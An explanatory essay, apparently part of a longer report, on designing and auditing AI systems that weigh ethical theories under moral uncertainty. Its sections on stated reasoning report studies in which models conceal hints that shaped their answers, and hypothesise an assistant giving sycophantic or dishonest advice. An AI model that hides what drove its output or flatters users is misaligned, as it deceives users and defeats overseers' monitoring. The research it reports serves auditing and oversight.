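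Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and software used the answers to learn how much weight to give each factor. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. They then saw graphs of both models and reviewed the cases where the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answers. Ten chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose the rules they had written. One of these five preferred his own rules although they predicted his answers only 76 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles he had reflected on, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. An auditor would have been mistaken to assume that the model that best predicted his choices was the policy he intended.

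For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda vote combines the rankings. Staff have 46 per cent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11, the averages of the participants' proposals. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, each with its Borda score, its average rank among each group, and the factors on which it stands out. The dispatcher makes the final choice, so an audit would also have to record that choice.

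Participants, none of whom had a background in programming, generally understood the graphs and thought the vote was fair. Staff discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often included none of those choices.

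All the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups had increased their trust. After seeing the other models, however, one volunteer trusted the charity less because staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still trusted the algorithm. A donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. His reason is understandable, but it doesn't show that he could have spotted a faulty recommendation.

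The participants were a small group of volunteers, and the researchers did not test the algorithm in live use. They replayed five months of past records, and the algorithm spread 1,760 donations more evenly than the dispatchers had (a Gini index of 42 against 68, where 0 is perfect equality), with slightly shorter journeys. A wrapper's developer could replay old cases in the same way to see what a new setting would have changed.

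The models were easy to inspect mostly because they were simple. Lee and colleagues say that using their method with hundreds of features will take further research. An evaluator that reads the carer's message in ordinary English has no fixed list of features to plot on a graph.

### Combining the voters before use

The food-matching algorithm took about five seconds to produce its recommendations, which is too long for a car whose brakes have failed. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) therefore combines the voters' models beforehand. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million people made about 18 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each voter's model is a list of 23 weights on features such as whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians. The researchers averaged these lists,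 and the car picks the option that scores highest under the average weights.

This shortcut produced the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models, estimated by sampling, in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

As in distillation, most of the aggregation takes place before use, but here it produces 23 numbers that an auditor can read. An auditor can see, for example, whether men and women carry different weights, which the researchers say is contentious. So aggregating in advance doesn't by itself make a system opaque. A distilled policy is hard to inspect mainly because it is a large neural network.

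Averaging does hide disagreement, as it did with the image classifiers. A weight of 0 on sparing passengers could mean that nobody cares or that the voters are evenly split, and an auditor would need the original models to tell which. The 98.2 per cent figure measures agreement with models of the voters, not with the voters themselves, each of whom had answered only about 14 questions. In the researchers' simulations, models learned from 30 answers per voter produced the correct winner only 84.3 per cent of the time.

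### Testing a distilled policy

If the developer has kept the theories' scores for the training cases, an auditor can recompute the verdicts, check that the training labels match them, and look for missing kinds of case. The auditor could also tell whether the developer had trained on sampled votes and so installed Borda instead of MEC. But the policy may not have learned what these records show it was meant to learn.

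An auditor needs to test the system on new cases. Vijayaraghavan and Badea point out that a machine could pass a test of matching moral answers by memorising enough of them, which wouldn't guarantee that it could cope outside its training set. They also think an explicit moral framework makes a black box easier to trust, because testers can compare its answers with what the framework implies. An aggregation rule allows this comparison by giving an expected verdict for any new case the evaluator can score.

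If the policy agrees with the rule in all of 1,000 randomly chosen new cases, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees in no more than about 0.3 per cent of such cases, which could still mean 3,000 disagreements in a million conversations. This limit applies only to conversations like those tested, and only if the evaluator's verdicts are correct.

To investigate the brother's complaint, the auditor can score the assistant's reply and some alternatives. The auditor can also ask the same question 100 times to measure how often the policy lies. If the assistant did lie to the parent, neither test would explain why. Implied credences wouldn't explain it either, because they summarise the pattern of the assistant's choices without identifying what caused any one of them.

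The developer could test whether the verdicts shaped the behaviour by training a second copy of the policy with different verdicts for some of the cases. If both copies lie to the parent equally often, the original verdicts on those cases probably had little effect on that reply. This test takes a lot of computation for a large model, but it gives better evidence than the policy's own explanation.

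### Stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor has something to read even when no module has recorded a calculation. This reasoning is useful only if it includes what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. When the hint changes a model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning shows that the model used it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

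*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did, so an auditor has to test the particular model in use.

Hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user had one of the lowest rates, at 53.9 per cent. Such hints could easily affect moral advice. If the carer writes that she would rather say the pet is fine, the assistant might recommend the lie to please her and then justify it by citing the parent's wellbeing. The auditor could send the question with and without that remark. If only the version with the remark produces the lie, and the reasoning never mentions her preference, the explanation has left out a factor that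 affected the advice.

An auditor's findings also depend on which text they read. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Models may recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their output, as he suggests, but a final answer is also usually shorter than the reasoning and leaves out much of it. Either way, a developer who stores only the final answers loses most of this evidence.

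The exact percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The questions also tested knowledge rather than posing moral dilemmas. He cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's reasoning can help people monitor it even when that reasoning doesn't mirror its internal computation. A bad plan in the reasoning is stronger evidence of a problem than a harmless-looking explanation is evidence that nothing is wrong.

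Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found that when it led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A developer who distils moral verdicts by rewarding only the final reply gives the model no direct incentive to explain itself accurately. Anthropic's experiments suggest that training on replies that explain the verdict may help the model generalise, but the model might also learn to produce the explanation regardless of what led to its choice.

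A wrapper's evaluator can also give misleading reasons for its scores. The auditor can still check how the wrapper combined the scores, because that calculation doesn't depend on the reasons.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Published evaluations of moral competence give an auditor limited help. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence. All but one tested the models' verdicts. Thirty-three also asked for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none investigated whether a justification was the real basis for the verdict.

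Three-quarters of the papers compared models' answers with some reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is often no correct answer to match. They would rather know whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. An auditor of a moral-uncertainty system does have a precise standard, which is the verdict that the intended credences imply. But that standard only tests whether the system follows its settings, not whether the settings are good.

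Only 13 of the papers tested whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook at run time. This matters especially for a wrapper that uses a single language model to score replies under every theory. *MoReBench* comes closer to what an auditor needs because it has expert criteria and cases for separate ethical frameworks. But a model could still meet such criteria by listing considerations that had no effect on its answer.

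Snoswell and colleagues also found that nearly all the tests describe a case in a few sentences that already pick out the morally important facts. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. A test case about the carer would probably state that her parent has dementia. In real use, the assistant might have to infer it from a pharmacy receipt among 200 emails. If the assistant missed the receipt, both a wrapper's log and a policy's stated reasoning could still look faultless.

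### Looking inside the policy

An auditor with access to a distilled policy's internal activations could test whether it represents the theories' judgments. One method is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts something, such as a reply's deontological score, from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the information is present, but the policy may not use it. For example, a policy can learn to tell lies from truths just by reading a great deal of text, and may not use that distinction when choosing a reply. Similarly, a policy with a separate output for each theory's scores could produce accurate scores that have no influence on its reply.

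To test for influence, the auditor has to change the activations. When the only options are the lie and the blunt truth, MEC switches to the lie if the deontological score for the truth falls from 10 to 9. The auditor could reduce the corresponding signal inside the policy by a similar amount and check whether its reply also switches.

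## How can credences be changed later, and can the designs be combined?

Suppose the developer of the carer's assistant moves 5 percentage points of credence from deontology to utilitarianism. If the lie and the blunt truth are the only options, the verdict changes:

| Option | MEC total with the old credences (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | MEC total with the new credences (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
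| A: lie | 5.00 | 5.40 |
| B: blunt truth | 5.25 | 4.90 |

A wrapper would choose the lie from the next message onwards. A distilled policy would behave as before until the developer retrained it. If the gentle deferral is also available, the wrapper would still choose that, because it still has the highest score, 7.70.

### Retraining on new credences

The first part of retraining takes little work if the developer kept each theory's scores for the training cases. The developer can then recompute every verdict with the new credences and relabel the cases where the verdict changes. If the stored data contain only the winning options, the evaluator has to score everything again.

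The training itself can leave traces of the old credences. Suppose the developer continues to train the distilled policy on the new totals, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from that policy. The first round of training multiplied the starting policy's probabilities by exp(V₁(y)/β), where V₁ is the old total. The second round multiplies the result by exp(V₂(y)/β), where V₂ is the new one, so the final policy is proportional to

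p₀(y) · exp((V₁(y) + V₂(y))/β)

MEC totals are weighted averages, so adding the old and new totals gives twice the total for credences halfway between them. The retrained policy therefore acts on credences of 0.475 in utilitarianism and 0.325 in deontology, with β halved. With β = 0.5 and only the first two options available, the ideal policy lies 49 per cent of the time under the old credences and 81 per cent under the new ones. Continued training would stop at 72 per cent. The developer can avoid this shortfall by measuring the penalty from the original starting policy.

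### How quickly should credences change?

Fast changes are a disadvantage if the credences move for no good reason. Under MEC, the choice between the lie and the blunt truth depends on whether the credence in deontology is above one-third. Suppose 35 per cent of the public supports deontology, and the developer sets the credences by surveying 1,000 people. Sampling error alone would put the result below one-third in about one survey in seven. A parent who asked about the pet before and after such a survey could then get opposite advice, even though nobody had changed their mind.

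A design that is easy to edit is also easier for an intruder to tamper with. In one experiment, changing a single line of code turned a helpful robot into a harmful one. Tampering with a distilled policy requires access to its parameters and some training, although earlier research found that as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Even so, the wrapper's speed seems worth having. Developers will discover many mistakes in the credences only when the system is in use, and they can slow changes to a wrapper with approvals and scheduled reviews but have no comparable way to speed up training. The rules could also differ by type of change, so that staff might be free to immediately make the assistant refer more cases to people, while a new credence would need a second person's approval and a replay of old cases.

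A wrapper can even change the credences for a single case. Szabo and Modgil describe a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade, with scarce insulin in the left room and an unconscious patient in the right. Its credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has no time to predict properly, so it multiplies the utilitarian credence for the left room by a reliability factor of 0.1. After rescaling, the credences for that room are 0.13 and 0.87. A second rule, which uses the smaller of the credence and the reliability factor, gives 0.20 and 0.80. The credences for the right room stay the same because the robot can easily predict what happens there.

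This adjustment can make an option win even though every theory ranks it lower. In another of Szabo and Modgil's examples, two versions of utilitarianism score the left room 1 and 4, and the right room 0 and 3. After the adjustment, most of the credence for the right room is in the theory with the higher scores, so the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2. The result depends heavily on the reliability factor of 0.1, which they chose for illustration. In a wrapper, a developer could correct that number as easily as any other setting.

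### A policy that takes the credences as an input

Ecoffet and Lehman show how a trained policy can accept new credences without retraining. Their agents move around small grids based on the trolley problem. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new credences at random and gives them to the agent along with the description of the grid. A separate network for each theory estimates how much choiceworthiness will follow from each possible move, according to that theory. The agent then picks the move a with the highest total:

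Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a, C) − μᵢ) / σᵢ(C)

This is variance voting, where C is the list of credences and s is the current situation. Qᵢ is theory i's estimate, μᵢ is the average of that estimate over the available moves, and σᵢ is the theory's typical spread. Early in training, the agent also makes some random moves to explore.

After each move, training adjusts each theory's estimate towards the choiceworthiness of that move plus the estimate for the agent's next move. That next move has to be the compromise between the theories. In one of the grids, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to his guard. If the utilitarian network is trained on the assumption that the push will follow, it votes strongly for the lie. The deontological vote may then block the push, so the agent has lied for nothing. Agents trained on this mistaken assumption often did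 this.

After training, the developer can enter a credence of 0.50 instead of 0.45, and the networks give the corresponding estimates. Ecoffet and Lehman mapped their agents' choices across 300 splits of credence between utilitarianism and deontology.

The spread σᵢ must also depend on the credences, because they influence which situations the agent faces. With a high credence in deontology, the agent that manages the parent's home care might keep the present agency and never have to decide about the false declaration. With a lower credence, it might cancel the contract and face that decision, on which the deontological scores are far apart. Deontology's average spread is therefore larger when its credence is lower. A fixed σᵢ would scale the theory's votes according to decisions that the agent no longer faces. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore train another network for each theory to predict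 the variance of that theory's estimates from the credences.

This dependence can prevent the agent from settling on a choice. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two theories have equal credence and disagree equally strongly about which of two paths to take. Each path leads to another decision. On the first path, the variances are 1,252 for the theory that prefers the second path and 1,300 for the other. The theory with the lower variance has the stronger vote, so the agent switches to the second path. There the variances are reversed, and the agent switches back. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a policy that chooses between the paths at random could settle at 50 per cent each, but they did not test one. In their experiments, the variances did settle.

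MEC avoids this complication if the theories share a scale, because the reward is then the credence-weighted sum. But under either rule, a credence-conditioned policy handles only the kinds of change it was trained for. A policy like Ecoffet and Lehman's also takes only one list of credences per situation, so it would need a different input to apply Szabo and Modgil's separate credences for each room. A wrapper can add a new theory as soon as the evaluator can score replies under it, and can switch from MEC to Borda by changing a formula.

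### Setting weights in language models

Researchers have built larger systems of this kind for language models, with objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The weights on these objectives enter the reward as credences enter MEC, although the objectives are not ethical theories. *One Model for All* (2026) calls the aim controllability, meaning that a model trained once responds systematically to the weights a user states. Ordinary alignment training instead commits the model to one average preference, chosen by the developer.

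Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method, MAESTRO, trains the model by rewarding it with the weighted sum of its scores on each objective. When the researchers sampled mostly balanced weights during training, the model traded off harmlessness and helpfulness well but covered few of the possible trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its sampling towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Random sampling of credences could likewise leave a moral policy reliable at some settings and poor at others, so a developer should test the model at new credences before using them.

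Lee and colleagues compared the cost of several methods on one pair of objectives, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | What the developer trains | GPU hours | How new weights take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each setting | 11 models for 11 settings | 101.94 | Train another model |
| Rewarded Soups | One model per objective | 18.53 | Average the models' parameters again |
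| MAESTRO | One model | 8.95 | Change the prompt |

MAESTRO also gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks, though these were its designers' own tests. A model trained on one pair of objectives could partly follow weights on another pair when the designers changed only the prompt. Its replies covered a range four to five times as wide as an untrained model's did with the same prompts. A conditioned policy might therefore respond somewhat to an ethical theory that was missing from its training. But if the weights are in the prompt, a carer could type her own percentages into her message, and the model might follow those instead of the developer's.

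In multi-objective decoding, developers train one model per objective and combine the models' predictions for each token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. This works because of the formula for the optimal policy. If model i is optimal for theory i, it gives reply y a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(CWᵢ(y)/β). Multiplying the models, each raised to the power of its credence cᵢ, gives

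Πᵢ pᵢ(y)^cᵢ ∝ p₀(y) · exp(Σᵢ cᵢ · CWᵢ(y) / β)

The right side is the optimal policy for the MEC totals. With a separate model for each of the three theories, a developer could in principle get the ideal distilled policy for any credences without retraining.

Multiplying the models gives a very different result from choosing one at random. With β = 0.5, the carer's utilitarian model would lie more than 99 per cent of the time, and the deontological one would be blunt just as often. The care-ethics model would choose the gentle deferral 65 per cent of the time and otherwise lie. Choosing a model at random according to the credences would produce the deferral in 13 per cent of replies, while multiplying the models would produce it in 80 per cent.

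The formula is exact for whole replies, but Shi and colleagues approximate it one token at a time because the exact version would have to consider every possible reply. In their tests with three equally weighted objectives, the method earned 12.8 per cent more reward than Rewarded Soups. They also prove that averaging parameters isn't guaranteed to produce the optimal policy. But their method has to run every model at each step, and it did worse than retraining for a particular balance of harmlessness and humour. It also accepts negative weights, which a developer of a moral system should block, because giving a theory negative credence would reward whatever it condemns.

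More recent work tries to reduce the computing resources needed or adjusts the weights automatically. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines parameter merging with guidance as the model generates text, partly because running several models takes extra time and memory. *MAVIS* (2025) argues that methods such as merging still require computationally intensive training of the language model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with one reward model per objective and weights from the user. This is close to a wrapper that acts on every token.

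Some methods use weights that differ from the ones the user set. *MATO* (2026) increases the weight of objectives that the reply has not yet addressed well, but limits how far the weights can move from the user's choice. An auditor of a similar moral system would need a record of both the user's weights and the adjusted ones. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises for the least favourable weights. In the carer example, the simplest version of that idea is to pick the reply with the highest minimum score. The blunt truth's lowest score is 2 and the lie's is 0, so the blunt truth would win whatever the credences were. That would prevent reversals, but it would also let a theory with 1 per cent credence decide the outcome.

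### Written rules at run time

Companies already use models that apply editable rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written content policy and a message or conversation, then judge whether the content breaks the policy. A games forum, for example, could write rules about posts that discuss cheating and revise them without retraining the model. These models apply content rules, not ethical theories, and have no credences to combine. A moral wrapper could use a similar model to score replies under each theory and weight the scores separately.

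The older method is to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The classifier learns the rules only indirectly, from the labels, much as a distilled policy learns the developer's intentions from verdicts. When the rules change, the developer must retrain the classifier. OpenAI says its internal version of the new tool, Safety Reasoner, lets it update rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a product with stricter rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

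This flexibility takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16 per cent of total compute. To limit the load, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs closer review, and runs some reviews in the background. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Training may therefore be the better choice when the rules are stable and there is plenty of labelled data.

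Applying several sets of rules at once is also difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a test that counts an answer as correct only if it is right under every set of rules. The two models scored 46.3 and 43.6 per cent, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2. The test is strict, since a model that was right 80 per cent of the time on each of three sets, with unrelated errors, would score only 51 per cent. The report also warns that the models' written reasoning may not reflect the rules they were given. After editing the rules, a developer should check that the judgments have changed as intended.

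### Keeping a wrapper around a trained policy

A developer can train the policy on verdicts and keep the wrapper as a check. The wrapper can only choose among the drafts the policy proposes, and training makes the policy more likely to propose a suitable one. Before training, only 15 per cent of batches of eight drafts included the gentle deferral. The ideal policy for β = 0.5 writes it 80 per cent of the time, so a batch of two drafts would include it 96 per cent of the time. The wrapper can apply new credences immediately while the developer prepares the next round of training.

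Very strong training undermines that second advantage. Suppose the lie and the blunt truth are the only options, and the developer trains the policy on the old credences with β = 0.05. About 1 per cent of the policy's drafts then contain the lie. After the credences change, the wrapper ranks the lie higher, but only about 8 per cent of batches of eight drafts contain it. A developer who expects to revise the credences should therefore preserve some variety in the drafts, perhaps by prompting the policy to write one from each theory's point of view.

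To save computation, the wrapper could run only on high-stakes cases. If a wrapped reply takes ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, wrapping 5 per cent of conversations adds 45 per cent to the total, compared with 900 per cent for wrapping them all. The model that selects these cases must miss very few, since a missed case gets no check. It should also look at each theory's scores separately, because two options can have close totals even when one theory scores one of them very low.

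The wrapper can also run in the background to detect drift. Suppose the policy and the wrapper disagree in 4 per cent of cases at release. If the developer compares them on 1,000 conversations a week, a rise to 6 per cent would be more than three standard errors above the original rate, and so unlikely to be chance. The cause could be a change in the policy, the evaluator or the mix of conversations. Running a fixed set of old cases through the current policy and the original version of the evaluator would help to identify the cause. A deliberate change of credences should also raise the disagreement rate, and if it doesn't, the new settings may not be in use.

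How much the second layer adds depends on where the errors come from:

| Source of error | Can the wrapper detect it? |
|---|---|
| The policy failed to learn some verdicts | Yes, if the evaluator scores those cases correctly |
| Later training changed the policy | Yes, under the same condition |
| The evaluator mislabelled the training cases, and the wrapper uses the same evaluator | Rarely |
| Both layers rely on the same misleading summary of the case | No |
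| The developer chose poor credences | No |

Suppose the policy gives a bad reply in 10 of every 100 cases, 8 because it learned a mistake from the evaluator's labels and 2 because it failed to learn a correct verdict. A wrapper that uses the same evaluator could remove at most those 2, while an independent evaluator that caught nine-tenths of all bad replies would leave only 1. When the policy and wrapper share an evaluator, close agreement between them shows mainly that the training worked, since both may make the same mistake, such as underestimating how often a parent finds out about a lie.

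### What developers do

OpenAI combines training with separate checks. It trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies so that they can reason about what is safe, which it calls deliberative alignment. Other models then check the results. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner examines it. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. So a large company has found the combination practical, although its rules concern safety and don't involve credences in ethical theories.

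In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones. Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting one fixed framework, and adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. A few hard constraints are exempt from this weighing. The constitution doesn't assign credences to theories or specify an aggregation rule, so it leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment.

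Anthropic uses the constitution in training, which makes this approach closer to distillation than to a wrapper. The approach can take in considerations that nobody has put into a theory, and it avoids arbitrary numbers. But it gives developers no explicit credence to change, for example from 0.45 to 0.50. Anthropic can revise the text, as it expects to, but a revision affects a model's trained judgment only through more training. An auditor would also have no exact verdict to compare with Claude's answer.

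### Where should morality reside?

In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) argue for building moral processing into a language model's architecture. They think current methods rely too much on static inputs such as collections of moral judgments. They focus on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's representation of another. They connect it with the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of "loving attention", a patient and just way of looking at other people that shows them more clearly. A developer might pursue this by changing the training objective, adjusting weights at run time, or redesigning the attention mechanism.

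Bombaerts and colleagues' argument against relying on a wrapper alone has some force. If the assistant overlooks the pharmacy receipt that reveals the parent's dementia, a wrapper that receives only the assistant's summary and drafts can't correct the omission. The assistant has to notice what matters first. It is much less clear that changing the attention mechanism would help. Bombaerts and colleagues describe the similarity between human and machine attention as only functional, and call their work exploratory. A moral tendency spread through a model's attention weights would also be hard to inspect or revise. They present the idea as a complement to external constraints, so a developer could pursue it and still keep a wrapper.

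In his 2026 paper, Bombaerts divides the whole deployed system into seven components: the neural network, the pre-training data, alignment training, the system prompt, moderation, run-time processes such as document retrieval, and the user interface. He borrows the idea of structural coupling from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which systems disturb but don't control one another. A change in one component may therefore affect the others without making them conform to it. He compares training methods such as fine-tuning to a photograph of a river, which records the water at one moment but can't show how it moves.

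One objection is that if morality belongs to the whole system, nobody is responsible for it. Bombaerts accepts that this makes responsibility harder to assign, but replies that it is already divided among the teams that build the components, and that his scheme at least makes the division visible. The reply is fair if each team has specific duties. His more technical hypotheses remain untested, including the hypothesis that a model's internal representations of moral concepts change before it visibly fails. He says his approach would add little if ordinary training kept the components consistent and those representations stable.

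The idea of coupled components is useful even without the rest of Luhmann's theory, because several parts of the carer's assistant could contain the developer's moral choices. The new credences might take effect in the wrapper while the policy still reflects the old ones. The system prompt might forbid lying, and a moderation filter might block false reassurance to patients. If the only drafts were the lie and the blunt truth, the wrapper would choose the lie and the filter would block it, leaving the carer without an answer.
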